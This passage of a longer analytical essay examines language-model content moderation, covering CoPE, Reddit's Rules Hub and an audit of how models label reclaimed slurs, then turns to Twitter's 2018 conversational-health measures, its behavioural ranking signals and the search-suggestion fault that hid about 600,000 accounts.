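One badly labelled comment among thousands in a training set makes little difference, but a small flaw in a prompt can affect every decision. An engineer who tidies up the prompt's formatting may change which posts the software hides, even though the published policy stays the same. Someone watching a dashboard could mistake this change, too, for Goodhart drift. Palla and colleagues recommend trying several wordings before choosing one, and logging every change and the reason for it. They warn that even with a log, it can be hard to tell after a bad decision whether the policy's wording or the model's interpretation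 of it was at fault.

### Training a model to follow the text

Some developers have built models specifically to apply written moderation policies. In 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard with open weights, so anyone can download and run it. As Neumann and colleagues describe it, a developer supplies a written policy, and the model reasons over it and returns a label with an explanation.

CoPE (Content Policy Evaluator) is a small model for the same purpose. People's ideas of hate speech overlap a good deal, so a model could answer from a general notion of hate speech instead of the policy it is given and still be right most of the time. Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues (2025) wanted to rule out this shortcut in *CoPE*.

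The proposed solution, contradictory example training, pairs the same post with policies that classify it differently. A broad policy might forbid slights against many groups, while a narrow one might forbid only threats of violence against a few. A post that calls some nationality lazy violates the broad policy but not the narrow one. A model that gives the same answer under both policies must be wrong once, and it can learn to get both right only by using the text of the policy.

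This works only if each policy gives one clear answer for each post. To find unclear wording, Chakrabarti and colleagues used a procedure they call Binocular Labeling:

1. They drafted a policy by hand and had a language model, Claude 3 Opus, restate it in different words with the same meaning.
2. SafetyKit, a moderation tool built on GPT-4, labelled the same texts under both versions.
3. People reviewed only the texts that had received different labels, and decided which label was the more faithful reading of the original draft.
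4. They revised the draft to remove the ambiguity and started again, until the two sets of labels matched with an F1 above 0.9.

They then wrote about two looser and two stricter versions of each policy. For some topics they also changed small details, such as dropping one group from the list of protected ones, which gave those topics about 15 to 25 policies each. They used this material to fine-tune Gemma 2, an open Google model with nine billion parameters. The fine-tuned model answers 0 or 1 in under a fifth of a second. Kath and colleagues explain that speed matters because running a large model on every post is often too slow and expensive, so platforms tend to save it for difficult cases.

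The table gives F1 scores, in percent, for CoPE, GPT-4o and a general-purpose model of about CoPE's size.

| Test | CoPE | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech (internal) | 91 | 87 | 73 |
| Hate speech (Ethos, a public dataset) | 84 | 84 | 74 |
| Toxic speech (internal) | 90 | 75 | 49 |
| Sexual content (internal) | 89 | 82 | 64 |
| Self-harm (internal) | 88 | 88 | 70 |
| Harassment (internal) | 73 | 30 | 50 |

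Harassment was the hardest category for CoPE. GPT-4o wrongly flagged no posts in that category but found only 17% of the violations, while CoPE found 78% and was wrong in 31% of its flags. Chakrabarti and colleagues don't know whether the dataset or the subject made the category hard.

These results are impressive for a model that runs on a single consumer-grade graphics card, but Zentropi, the lead authors' company, makes CoPE, and most of the test sets are internal. The labels in those sets also seem to come from the same procedure as the training data. In that procedure, people checked only the texts on which SafetyKit's two readings differed, so if it misread a post the same way twice, the error was recorded as the correct label. On the public dataset, LlamaGuard 3 and ShieldGemma, two moderation models trained on fixed categories, scored 83 and 82, barely below CoPE. The ability to follow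 an unusual policy gave little advantage there, probably because the dataset's definition of hate speech is fairly ordinary. A more direct test would give the model each post under two opposed policies and count how often its answer changed as it should. Chakrabarti and colleagues acknowledge that the field has no established measure of this ability.

CoPE also fulfils a different hope from that of Kath and colleagues. Its makers want it to apply the "plain meaning" of a policy, and they left out any policy that would require guessing an author's intentions or checking whether a claim is true. If the forum's owners carelessly banned all swearing, CoPE ought to hide the warning that saved somebody's files. This is entrenchment in Schauer's sense, and there is a good case for it. Chakrabarti and colleagues point out that nearly all decisions on large platforms already come from classifiers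 or from front-line reviewers who are mostly not allowed to use discretion. If a model applies the policy literally, the owners at least know what to expect, and they can fix a bad result by rewriting the policy. The approach makes decisions follow the policy more closely, but it does not correct a policy that fails to capture the owners' goal.

### Reddit's Rules Hub

Reddit's Rules Hub uses language models to judge whether a post goes against the "intent" of a subreddit's rule, whereas AutoModerator looks for listed words and patterns. Horne (2026), in *Reddit is letting AI decide when your post breaks the rules*, reports that Reddit tested the system for several months with moderators from more than 700 communities. In August 2026 the company opened it to newly created subreddits and planned a wider release later in the year.

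Moderators still write the rules. According to Reddit's announcement, quoted in *Reddit expands test of moderation tools* (Hutchinson, 2026), they choose which rules to automate and what happens to a post that breaks one. The tool can send the post to a review queue, filter it or remove it. Moderators can try a rule on older posts before switching it on, and can later check the logs to see why the tool acted.

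The trial run is an improvement on waiting for complaints, which is how moderators usually learned of AutoModerator's mistakes. Moderators could take a few hundred old posts, decide which ones break the rule, and only then look at the tool's decisions. This would give them a fair estimate of the translation error before the rule affects anyone. It would not show how members will write once they know about the rule.

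Horne and The Next Web's *Reddit’s new Rules Hub uses AI to enforce moderation by intent* (2026) gives no error rates for the tool. The test covered fewer than 1% of Reddit's more than 100,000 communities, and some of the moderators came from Reddit's advisory network, so their subreddits may not be typical.

Reddit says Rules Hub isn't ready to replace existing systems in larger or more complicated communities. The Next Web reports that Reddit has promised to leave enforcement as it is until moderators have helped test the replacements. Some moderators doubt that this will happen soon. *Reddit mods*, a newsletter item by Scott, quotes one who said Rules Hub could enforce only two of their subreddit's eight rules, and reports that a Reddit vice-president conceded it was "not even close" to replacing AutoModerator. One moderator's count is weak evidence, and it doesn't show why Rules Hub couldn't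 enforce the other six rules. The model may have misread them, or they may concern something like how often a member posts, which nobody can judge from a single post.

### Reclaimed slurs

Reclaimed words are a hard test for any model that is supposed to apply a policy's purpose. A rule against hate speech exists partly to protect the people who use such words among themselves, so hiding their posts defeats that purpose. In *Policy Over Purpose*, Chance and Chang (2026) audited how eight language models handle three of these words: the n-word, the f-word (the slur for gay men) and the b-word. They used 300 posts, 100 for each word, and at least five members of the relevant community had labelled each post. By majority vote, about 59% of the posts used the word in a reclaimed sense, and the rest were derogatory.

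The eight models form four pairs, each with one model built for moderation and one general-purpose counterpart. Chance and Chang asked the general-purpose models whether the word was reclaimed or derogatory, and why. Most of the moderation models don't answer such questions, so Chance and Chang had to convert their output.

| Moderation model | General-purpose counterpart | What counted as "derogatory" from the moderation model |
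|---|---|---|
| Omni-Moderation (OpenAI) | GPT-4o | Its answer to the same question |
| LlamaGuard 3 (Meta) | Llama 3.1 8B | A verdict of "unsafe" |
| ShieldGemma (Google) | Gemma 2 9B | A violation probability above 0.5 |
| WildGuard (Allen Institute for AI) | WildLlama 7B | A verdict of "harmful request" |

For comparison they also ran Perspective, with a threshold of 0.7 on its score for attacks on identity.

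They measured agreement with the community labels by Cohen's kappa, which allows for the agreement that two judges would reach by luck:

κ = (A − C) / (1 − C)

Kappa is (A − C) / (1 − C), where A is the share of posts on which the model and the annotators agree, and C is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each uses each label. Perfect agreement gives a kappa of 1. If the annotators call 59% of these posts reclaimed and a model labels half of them reclaimed at random, the two would agree on 50% of the posts (0.59 × 0.5 + 0.41 × 0.5). A model that uses the labels equally often but agrees with the annotators on 65% of posts has a kappa of 0.30, and one that agrees on 45% has a kappa of −0.10.

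Across all three words, kappa ranged from −0.10 to 0.30. A program that labeled every post as reclaimed would have been right 59% of the time, and only GPT-4o and Omni-Moderation beat that, after receiving extra instructions. Models built for moderation did not consistently do better or worse than their general-purpose counterparts. ShieldGemma did better, WildGuard did much worse, and the other two were close. Perspective was near the bottom, below most of the newer systems.

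The gap between policy and decision is clearest in LlamaGuard 3. Its written policy defines hate as content that "demeans or dehumanizes" people because of characteristics such as race. A friendly greeting that uses a reclaimed slur does neither, yet the model flagged reclaimed uses of the n-word and f-word at high rates and put them in the hate category, as it did real attacks.

Results were best for the b-word and worst for the n-word, where nearly every kappa was negative. With only 100 posts, a kappa near zero has a margin of error of roughly 0.2, so the models may have been guessing rather than systematically misjudging the word. Chance and Chang note that the burden falls particularly on Black users, and that their data can't establish the cause.

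### Adding an exemption to the policy

If a model misapplies a policy, the obvious remedy is to state the policy better. Chance and Chang gave the general-purpose models and Omni-Moderation a second prompt that defined reclaimed and derogatory use. ShieldGemma takes its policy as text, so they added a statement that reclaimed language is not a violation.

The exemption made ShieldGemma more lenient without making it consistently better at distinguishing reclaimed uses of slurs from derogatory ones. Its F1 for finding reclaimed posts rose from 0.45 to 0.64, but the probability it assigned to a violation fell for both kinds of post, by an average of 0.13 for reclaimed posts and 0.06 for derogatory ones. Chance and Chang call this fall "uniform", which overstates how even it was, since the average fall was about twice as large for reclaimed posts. However, that gap varied by slur. The falls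 were almost equal for the n-word, at 0.15 and 0.13, and for the b-word the probability fell further for derogatory posts.

Leniency alone raises F1 here because most of the posts are reclaimed. A program that called all of them reclaimed would have a precision of 0.59 and a recall of 1, for an F1 of 0.74, which is higher than ShieldGemma's improved score. On a site where most uses of these words are hostile, the same exemption could mainly let abuse through. A platform whose score improves after a policy edit therefore needs to check both kinds of error before it credits the new wording.

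The definitions also raised F1 for GPT-4o, Omni-Moderation and Gemma 2, but they lowered it for Llama 3 and WildLlama, whose changed answers were more often wrong than right. Chance and Chang also gave the models a harder task, sorting the posts into eight kinds of context, such as sarcasm or quotation. Adding definitions of all eight to the prompt lowered WildLlama's accuracy from 28% to 5%, well below random guessing, because the model put every post into one of just three categories.

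Adding the definitions changed the models' explanations more consistently than their decisions. Without the definitions, the explanations mentioned things in the posts, such as laughing emojis and hashtags, but with them the explanations repeated the prompt's vocabulary, whichever label the model had chosen. "Reclamatory", a word from the second prompt, became the most characteristic term in explanations of why a use of the n-word was *derogatory*. Chance and Chang accept that word counts can't show how a model reached its answer, but a moderator who reads a log full of phrases from the community's own rules could easily take them as proof that the model had applied those rules.

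### How far the slur audit reaches

The audited models were old or small by the standards of late 2026. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and the other general-purpose models have between seven and nine billion parameters. Their scores are a poor guide to how the strongest current models would handle the same posts. A better model may well pick up more of the cues in a post, since community members found enough of them to reach a majority view.

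WildGuard's F1 of zero deserves little weight. Its developers built it to judge requests that people make to chatbots, and Chance and Chang gave it ordinary posts that requested nothing. The other moderation models have a similar problem because the study treats "unsafe" or "harmful" as "derogatory", and a post can use a word affectionately while threatening somebody else. The study says Omni-Moderation returns scores for fixed categories but also reports written reasons from it, so some of those results may have come from GPT-4o itself, the model Omni-Moderation is built on.

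Chance and Chang conclude that only systems with their policy in the prompt can be steered, and they count LlamaGuard 3 among those that can't. But Neumann and colleagues describe Llama Guard as taking a safety taxonomy as input, so the result for LlamaGuard 3 may depend on how Chance and Chang ran the model.

The annotators had to assume that the author belonged to the group in question. The first prompt gave no information about the author, so the models had some reason to treat a slur as harmful. The second prompt included the annotators' assumption, which may explain part of the improvement, rather than the definitions. The second prompt is therefore the fairer comparison, but even with it, no model's kappa for the three words together exceeded 0.30.

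The posts are also unrepresentative of what people write on a platform. Of the 300, 141 come from DynaHate, a dataset whose entries people wrote to fool hate-speech classifiers, so the audit probably overstates how often these models would fail on ordinary posts.

A stronger model would not solve the whole problem, because a platform rarely knows who is speaking. The same sentence can be a greeting from one person and an attack from another, and the annotators' labels apply only to the greeting. Chance and Chang suggest automating decisions only where the speaker's identity doesn't matter and sending the rest to human reviewers. The alternative is to tell the model more about the speaker, which would mean keeping records of members' race or sexuality.

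### Rewriting the rules to suit the model

Neumann and colleagues argue that using a model to apply a policy may also change the policy. When volunteers moderate a community, they apply its rules, argue over difficult cases and revise the rules based on what they learned. If a model applies the rules instead, the volunteers get less practice and lose some of the knowledge that informed their revisions. They may then start rewording rules because the model keeps misinterpreting them. The guidelines come to depend on what the model can apply, and they change as new models come out.

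Suppose a forum has the rule "Be kind to beginners", but its moderation model keeps hiding blunt corrections and leaving sneers up. The moderators replace the rule with "Don't comment on another member's intelligence or experience." The model applies the new rule well, but it hides a kind comment, "You're clearly new to this, so back up your files first", and keeps an unkind one, "Questions like this rarely get an answer here". New members learn the rule as written, and after a few years the moderators who remember its purpose have left.

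This would be an odd form of Goodhart drift, because the community would be adjusting its stated goal to fit the proxy. An audit that compared the model's decisions with the current policy could easily miss the change, because agreement would have improved. To notice it, the forum would need to have kept some judgments that people made before the rewrite, with the original goal in mind.

Palla and colleagues had raised a similar worry a year earlier. They feared that policy experts would favour structured rules that a model handles well over flexible ones that serve people better, and that platforms would adopt much the same policies. They compared this convergence to American television in the 1950s and 1960s, when a shared code of standards made local stations more alike.

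This change in the rules remains a prediction. Neumann and colleagues wrote a short conceptual workshop paper without data, and they say only that rules "may" change in this way. The closest thing to evidence comes from the making of CoPE, whose team revised its policies to produce "a text that SafetyKit could more accurately interpret". This shows that the step comes naturally to people who work with such tools, but the team was writing training material that no community had to follow.

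Chakrabarti and colleagues suggest that having to spell out the criteria may be valuable in itself, because it replaces an assumed shared judgment with something people can read. Members of a subreddit with unwritten standards learn them by having posts removed. If a model's mistakes force the moderators to write down what they meant by "low effort", the definition helps newcomers as much as it helps the model. As Kaplow points out, people follow rules more closely when they can find out in advance how the rules apply.

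Large platforms were simplifying their rules for consistency long before language models, as Keller's account of artistic nudity shows. Language models might let them restore some of the detail. A model that takes its policy as text also lets a history forum and a joke forum use the same software with quite different rules, whereas a single purchased classifier applies one idea of toxicity to everyone. If models get better at interpreting loosely worded rules, moderators will also have less reason to reword them.

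These arguments are strongest for rules whose purpose fits into a few sentences. They are weaker for what Heitmayer's moderators called bad faith, which the moderators recognised from how a person responded to several warnings. Moderators might keep a rule against bad faith in the written policy but not automate it. That rule could then be neglected, because the model checks every post against the automated rules, while volunteers enforce the others when they have time.

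Researchers could use the gradual release of Rules Hub as a test. They could save subreddits' rules before those subreddits adopt the tool, then compare later changes with those in similar subreddits that don't adopt it. They could also ask moderators in both groups to judge the same set of old posts every few months. If Neumann and colleagues are right, the adopters' rules should become more literal, and their moderators' judgments should shift to match. If only the wording changed, the communities would just have explained their existing standards better.

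## Twitter's 2018 attempt to promote healthy conversation

Twitter's case can be traced from goal to rule because the company announced a goal, described the rule it then used, and sent executives to Congress to answer questions about both. Auditors usually start with a finished rule and work backwards to find what went wrong.

On 1 March 2018 Jack Dorsey, then Twitter's chief executive, committed the company to increasing "the collective health, openness, and civility of public conversation" and to being publicly accountable for its progress. *Twitter CEO Jack Dorsey Wants the Public's Help In Measuring Twitter's 'Health'* (Vanian, 2018) reports that Dorsey admitted Twitter had not foreseen the damage that harassment, bots and troll armies would do. Until then Twitter had mostly removed posts that broke its rules, but Dorsey now wanted a system that would encourage good debate. He also said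 he didn't know how to measure a healthy conversation, and asked the public for help.

### Four measures of health

Dorsey started with four measures from Cortico, a non-profit research organisation with roots in the MIT Media Lab. *Measuring The Health of Our Public Conversations* (Roy, Yi and Stevens, 2018) phrases each measure as a question and gives no formula, so the two right-hand columns below are illustrations, not Cortico's proposals.

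| Measure | Cortico's question | Data that might answer it | How the data could mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared attention | Do people talk about the same things? | Topics of posts by different groups | Groups with separate hobbies would look unhealthy |
| Shared reality | Do they use the same facts? | Links and factual claims that groups have in common | People also link to articles in order to mock them |
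| Variety | Do they come across different opinions grounded in shared reality? | The posts each user saw, sorted by viewpoint | A post can appear on a screen without anyone reading it |
| Receptivity | Are they open, civil and listening to different opinions? | Replies between groups, scored for civility and for whether they address the other side's point | Someone can change her mind and write nothing |

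Shared attention is the easiest to compute. Suppose one group of users devotes 50% of its posts to an election, 30% to sport and 20% to films, and another devotes 20% to the election, 30% to sport and 50% to music. Adding up the smaller share for each topic gives an overlap of 50%. But someone must decide how broad a topic is. If "sport" means football for the first group and cricket for the second, counting them as separate topics reduces the overlap to 20%.

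Shared reality is harder to measure, and Dorsey interpreted it oddly. He told the House Committee on Energy and Commerce on 5 September 2018 that the measure concerns whether people share facts, "not whether the facts are true or false" (*Twitter*, hearing transcript, 2019). By that definition, a group that all believed the same hoax would get a perfect score.

Measuring variety requires records of what people saw, which only Twitter had. Yet when Twitter invited outside researchers to propose measures that spring, it offered them only public data. They could see who had replied to whom, but would have had to guess what had appeared on anyone's screen. Receptivity combines openness, civility and listening, but software can easily score only civility. A platform that used a toxicity score to measure receptivity would narrow the goal to civility.

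### The signals Twitter used instead

In May, while the company was still choosing among the proposals, Twitter announced a change to the way it ordered replies and search results. It would now take account of "behavioural signals", meaning facts about how an account acts and not what its posts say. The announcement gave some examples:

- the account has no confirmed email address;
- the same person signs up for several accounts at once;
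- the account repeatedly mentions people who don't follow it;
- its behaviour might indicate a coordinated attack.

Twitter was also looking at how accounts were connected to others that had broken its rules. Low-ranked posts stayed on the site, but readers had to click "Show more replies" or change a search setting to see them.

Twitter aimed this change at posts that broke no rule. It said that fewer than 1% of accounts made up the majority of those reported for abuse, but much of what people reported was allowed. Its stated goal was still healthy conversation, but it now tried to detect behaviour that would "distort and detract" from it. As a proxy for that behaviour, it used some combination of signals, most of which outsiders couldn't see.

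None of the signals that Twitter named measures attention, facts, variety or receptivity. But at the September hearing, Dorsey kept answering questions about the rule by talking about the health indicators. When Fred Upton, a Republican from Michigan, asked how Twitter determined that a user was trying to manipulate or divide a conversation, Dorsey replied with Cortico's four indicators, which he said the company was still trying to work out. When another member asked who defined fairness for the algorithms, Dorsey referred to the indicators again. A listener could easily have concluded that Twitter ranked posts by them.

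Dorsey's written evidence to the same committee, *Testimony of Jack Dorsey* (Dorsey, 2018), contains both ideas of health. It first uses "health" to refer to Twitter's efforts to reduce malicious activity, including spam and fake accounts. In the next sentence, Dorsey writes that Twitter measures health by evaluating how to encourage debate and critical thinking. Removing spam may well help people debate, but a site without spam could still be full of people who never listen to one another.

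There was still a good case for using the signals. Twitter operated in dozens of languages, and a signal such as an unconfirmed email address means the same in Hindi as in English, whereas Perspective scored an insult in one of those languages far below its equivalent in the other. A rule that doesn't use the text also can't misclassify "I am a gay man" as abuse. In *Testimony of Carlos Monje*, given to a Senate subcommittee on Twitter's behalf, Monje (2019) called the focus on behaviour "a robust defense against bias". Twitter said it combined thousands of signals so that no single one would decide the outcome.

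But innocent people can show several of these signals together. A patient might join Twitter to ask six hospitals about a drug shortage before confirming her email address. Because she repeatedly mentions accounts that don't follow her, she would resemble a troll to software that looks only at behaviour. Her post would stay up, but the hospitals' other readers might never click far enough to find it.

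Twitter had also originally designed some of its signals for other purposes. The blue tick began as a way to confirm that an account belonged to the Centers for Disease Control during the swine flu outbreak. By 2018, Dorsey told the House committee, some of Twitter's algorithms ranked accounts with the tick higher, although the company had paused verification because it had found so many faults. The tick was reasonable evidence of who was speaking, but much weaker evidence that the person had something useful to add.

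### What a fall in abuse reports shows

As evidence that the new ranking worked, Twitter cited early tests in which abuse reports fell by 4% from search and by 8% from conversations. The company said this meant fewer people were seeing posts that disrupted their experience, and Dorsey and Monje both called the figures "strong evidence" of this.

The claim that fewer people are seeing disruptive posts is probably true, but weak. Suppose readers see replies a million times and send 1,000 abuse reports. If Twitter hid replies at random until views fell to 920,000, it could expect about 920 reports, a fall of 8%. Fewer people would see disruptive posts, but only because fewer people would see posts of any kind. A more accurate filter could achieve the same fall in reports by removing just 10,000 views, if those views had produced 80 of the reports.

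The random filter leaves the rate at 1,000 reports per million views, while the well-aimed one lowers it to about 929. Reports per view, or the share of replies pushed out of sight, would have shown which kind of filter Twitter had, but Twitter published neither with the result. The low share of accounts involved is some evidence that the filter was well aimed. If those accounts wrote about 1% of replies, an 8% fall in reports would mean that the filter had found replies much more likely than average to be reported.

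Reports are also a loose proxy for abuse. Twitter itself had just said that much of what people reported broke no rule. People report opinions they dislike, and some victims of abuse never report it. A fall in reports could mean that readers saw less abuse, that they saw fewer opinions they disliked, or that they had given up on reporting.

In his opening statement to the House committee, Dorsey said the ranking system also used the number of abuse reports as a signal in deciding what appeared in search results and other shared spaces. Hiding the kinds of accounts that people report will almost automatically reduce the number of reports. John Shimkus, a Republican from Illinois, asked whether judging what "distorts" a conversation gave power to the loudest mob. Dorsey had said earlier that a report was one signal among hundreds and would not by itself lower anything's ranking. That reduces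 the danger from a mob, but the number of reports is still not an independent check on the filter.

Dorsey was open about wanting the number of abuse reports to fall, and said this might happen because there was less abuse or because Twitter's software recognised abuse before anyone had to report it. Detecting abuse earlier is a worthwhile aim because it spares victims the work of reporting, but it also means that reports could fall while people wrote as much abuse as ever.

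A fall in user reports can be more convincing when other evidence supports it, and Twitter offered such evidence for spam but not for abuse. In *Testimony of Jack Dorsey*, given to the Senate Intelligence Committee on the same day, Dorsey (2018) said that spam reports had fallen from about 25,000 a day in March to 17,000 in August, or by 32%. Over roughly the past year, the number of suspicious accounts that Twitter challenged to prove they were genuine had risen from 3.2 million a week to between 8.5 and 10 million. Some of those accounts no doubt belonged to real people, but the rise makes it plausible that better detection caused the fall in spam reports.

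Dorsey said that Twitter still removed a post only after somebody had reported it and a person had reviewed the report. By his account, a doctored picture of a gun pointed at Meghan McCain, who was mourning her father, had stayed up for five hours that summer. If users had reported less because they had lost faith in the system, Twitter would have removed less abuse, but its chosen measure would have improved.

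### The 600,000 missing accounts

In July 2018, people noticed that Twitter's search box no longer suggested certain politicians, even when someone typed their names. Gizmodo's *Twitter Responds to Claims of 'Shadow Banning'* says that Gizmodo found the change first and that Vice News then misrepresented it as partisan. On 26 July, President Trump accused Twitter of "shadow banning" prominent Republicans (Greenberg, 2018, *Shadow banning*). The phrase usually means hiding people's posts from others without telling them.

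Twitter's software had been estimating how likely each account was to be abusive and leaving the worst-scoring accounts out of the suggestions. One signal was the behaviour of an account's followers. In a statement quoted in Engadget's *Twitter again says it doesn't 'shadow ban'* (2018), the company said that some communities tried to boost one another's presence through coordinated engagement. It believed that such people had engaged with the representatives' accounts, and that this had removed those accounts from the suggestions.

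According to Hellard's *Twitter*, Twitter's signs of bad faith include which accounts someone follows and reposts, and how other users interact with that person. People choose whom they follow, so that choice is at least evidence about them, but they have very little control over who follows them. If 5,000 of a congresswoman's 50,000 followers belong to a ring whose members repost one another to look popular, the ring's conduct counts against her, although she never invited its members and may not know they exist.

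About 600,000 accounts worldwide dropped out of search suggestions, and most had nothing to do with politics. This was overreach, because the goal of healthy conversation didn't justify hiding people for their audience's conduct. The harm was limited, since the accounts and their posts still appeared in the full search results. Dorsey told the House committee that using the signal this way wasn't fair. Twitter removed the signal from search suggestions within 24 hours of identifying the problem. It also switched off a filter on the "Latest" tab, which lists search results from newest to oldest, because it decided that filtering there required more precision.

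Michael Burgess, a Texas Republican, asked whether Twitter would have fixed the fault if nobody had complained. Dorsey called the question fair and said user feedback had prompted the company to look deeper. Abuse reports could not have revealed the fault, because nobody files one about an account that fails to appear. In its July statement answering the complaints, Twitter said it knew its approach was "working because we see fewer abuse reports and spam reports" (Tsai, 2018, *Twitter and Shadow Banning*).

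### The dispute over partisan effect

Republicans at the hearing suspected bias, and Democrats thought the suspicion was absurd. Mike Doyle, a Pennsylvania Democrat, argued that a company hiding 600,000 accounts worldwide is an "equal opportunity shadow banner". Later, Steve Scalise, a Louisiana Republican, cited a Vice study of all 535 members of Congress that found only three missing from the suggestions, all conservative Republicans.

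Joe Barton, a Texas Republican, pressed Dorsey for the numbers by party. Dorsey agreed that the result "was not impartial", which the Associated Press's *Twitter CEO says 'shadow ban' not impartial* (2018) reported as a concession about the impact along party lines. The transcript is less clear, because when Barton asked whether Dorsey was agreeing that more Republicans than Democrats had been affected, Dorsey answered, "I didn't say that", and promised to send the figures.

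The following April, Monje said the fault had affected 53 accounts of American politicians, including ten Republican members of Congress. The others were campaign accounts of candidates "across the political spectrum". He mentioned no Democratic member of Congress. If there were none, chance alone is unlikely to explain the pattern. Seats were split about evenly, so ten members picked independently would all be Republicans only about once in a thousand tries. But the picks weren't independent, because a single ring of followers could have affected several politicians at once.

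These numbers are compatible with Twitter's statement that its software never considered party. If the accounts that boosted one another happened to follow certain Republicans, a signal based on followers would affect those Republicans most, whatever its designers intended. Because a rule can have a political effect without using political inputs, Dorsey's own standard of "impartial outcomes" was a better test than the company's good intentions.

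Two other pieces of evidence Twitter offered in its defence were weaker than they looked. First, it found no statistically significant difference in how often people viewed posts by Democratic and Republican members, after adjusting for followers and other factors. But the posts dated from 23 July to 13 August, and Twitter had repaired the suggestions by about 26 July, so the analysis mostly covered the period after the fault. The analysis also counted views of posts, not appearances in the search box. Second, Twitter said the affected members had gained followers unusually fast, but they had also just been in the national news, which may explain the gains.

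### Error or drift

The follower signal was mainly an error in translating Twitter's goal into a rule. Twitter treated followers' behavior as evidence about the person they followed, which was unsound even before anyone changed their behavior in response to the filter. Monje traced the fault to a change in how Twitter used its signals in search, so the mistake came from a design decision rather than developing gradually. Most of the accounts had nothing to do with politics, which also suggests a design error, since a campaign to game the system would more likely have had particular targets.

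The error did more harm once Twitter used its signals to exclude accounts. It had introduced them in May to order posts, where a slightly wrong score might move a reply down a few places. A list of search suggestions has room for only a few names, so an account is either on it or missing. The same proxy, with the same errors, can be tolerable for ranking and unacceptable for exclusion. Dorsey seems to have reached a similar view, because he told the committee that it wasn't fair to use a signal for filtering in general.

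Twitter's explanation partly supports calling the failure drift. It blamed coordinated groups, and Manheim and Garrabrant's adversarial variant of Goodhart's law requires people with aims of their own. But Twitter described those groups as trying to promote one another, not as adapting to the filter, and their effect on the representatives seems to have been a side effect. Drift could easily have followed once people knew that bad followers could hide an account, because a politician's enemies would have had a reason to follow her from a few thousand spam accounts. Greg Walden, the committee's chairman, asked whether bots could silence people in roughly this way, and Dorsey answered that Twitter looked for such patterns and balanced many signals. Twitter prevented this particular tactic from working through the search box by removing the follower signal.

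### Objections to the measures

Twitter acted on behavioural signals, not Cortico's measures, so its mistakes in 2018 are little evidence of whether those measures were any good. *Good Conversation* (2019), a philosophical essay from Cardiff University, examines that question, starting with the word "health". It argues that calling a conversation unhealthy encourages people to look for a disease, such as fake news, and to blame individuals for spreading it, much as advice about fast food turns a public problem into a matter of personal restraint. The essay uses the word "quality" instead.

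Its main argument uses a model of conversation developed by Robert Stalnaker and Craige Roberts. In this model, people in a conversation are trying to answer a question together, and they rely on a *common ground*, the set of claims they all take for granted. Shared attention roughly corresponds to having the same question, and shared reality to having a rich common ground. A program could in principle count the claims two speakers share, but it would need to know about the speakers and their earlier conversations, because their words don't reveal most of what they take for granted.

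The result also depends on the size of the group measured. Two friends who talk often will share a lot, but several hundred users picked at random won't, because some want to discuss politics while others prefer *Doctor Who* or ultra-running. According to the essay, there is nothing wrong with that. A smooth conversation also isn't always worth having, since talking easily with a white supremacist might require accepting many of her assumptions.

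The most serious objection is that the four measures conflict. People who share a background will score well on shared attention and shared reality but poorly on variety. People with very different backgrounds may challenge each other's assumptions, which the philosopher José Medina calls a useful kind of friction, but they will often talk past each other. The essay concludes that a conversation can be good or productive, but plausibly not both at once.

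A platform does not have to maximise all four measures. Cortico asked for different opinions "grounded in shared reality", which suggests that people should agree on some basic facts but can disagree about other things. Two people can accept the same unemployment figures and still disagree about the minimum wage. Vanian compared Dorsey's measures to a doctor checking body temperature, which should stay within a range. A platform could set a range for each measure and investigate when one left it, much as Tessa and colleagues' simulated moderator keeps several properties near their targets. The essay also says that shared attention and shared reality may be preconditions for conversation, which fits the idea of requiring enough of each rather than as much as possible.

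This answers the objection about conflict between the measures, but someone would still have to choose the ranges. It also does nothing about the common ground that speakers leave unspoken.

### What became of the measures

In July 2018, Twitter's *Measuring healthy conversation* announced that the company would fund two academic teams, chosen from more than 230 proposals. One team, at Oxford and Amsterdam, would study whether contact on Twitter between people of different backgrounds reduces prejudice, as it can offline. The team planned to adapt classifiers that detect positive sentiment, cooperative emotion and reasoning from several points of view.

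Rebekah Tromble, a political scientist then at Leiden, led the other team. Its grant ran from 2019 to 2021, according to Bocconi University's *Devising Metrics for Assessing Echo Chambers, Incivility, and Intolerance on Twitter*. The team replaced Cortico's list with four measures of its own, which MilaNLP's *Twitter Healthy Conversations* defines:

- *mutual recognition*, or how far people on opposing sides acknowledge and engage with each other's claims;
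- *diversity of perspectives*, which covers the range of claims on the platform and how likely users are to meet unfamiliar ones;
- *incivility*, which includes profanity and vulgarity;
- *intolerance*, meaning targeted attacks on people or groups, particularly over characteristics such as race, gender or religion.

Measuring incivility and intolerance separately improved on a single toxicity score. "Shit, don't run that command" is uncivil but harmless, while "I'm afraid people of your faith don't belong here" is polite but intolerant. The researchers argued that incivility can be useful in political debate, whereas intolerance threatens democracy. Mutual recognition is also easier to observe than receptivity, because a reply either addresses the other side's claim or doesn't.

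Times Higher Education's *Threatened scholars* (2019) reports that after Twitter announced the project, Tromble and her colleague Patricia Rossini received tens of thousands of hostile tweets, comments and emails, including death and rape threats.

MilaNLP describes what the team proposed to build but gives no results. Leiden University (2018) said that the researchers would be free to publish and that their findings would inform Twitter's policies. Dorsey promised Congress that the outcomes would be published in full. It is unclear how much the research changed Twitter's ranking.

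Cortico did not develop its measures beyond the four questions. In May 2023, it added a note to its original post saying that it "never worked on developing health metrics" and had instead turned to building alternatives to social media. Dorsey had promised in 2018 that Twitter would measure itself against the indicators and publish the results. It is uncertain whether Twitter ever published a value for any of the four, but when Monje described the company's progress in April 2019, the figures he gave were still the 4% and 8% falls in abuse reports.

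Outside researchers would now find it harder to compute such measures themselves, because the company has since ended free access to its data. In The Verge's *Twitter just closed the book on academic research*, Tromble said Twitter had gone from one of the most transparent platforms to "truly bottom of the barrel".

X, formerly Twitter, says on a help page that it never shadow bans but does rank posts "to create a more relevant experience". Relevance is a different goal from healthy conversation, since a reader may find a vicious quarrel relevant. The help page is undated, so it can't establish how X ranked replies in 2026 or whether it still used any of the 2018 signals.

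## Cases from Facebook, Tumblr and TikTok

In January 2018, a few weeks before Dorsey promised to make conversation on Twitter healthier, Facebook announced that it would reorder its News Feed, the list of posts users scroll through when they open the site, to bring people closer together. Unlike Twitter, which named some of its behavioural signals when it began to use them, Facebook kept its formula secret. Outsiders learned the details in autumn 2021, when newspapers reported on internal documents that Frances Haugen, a former employee, had copied.

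### Points for meaningful interaction

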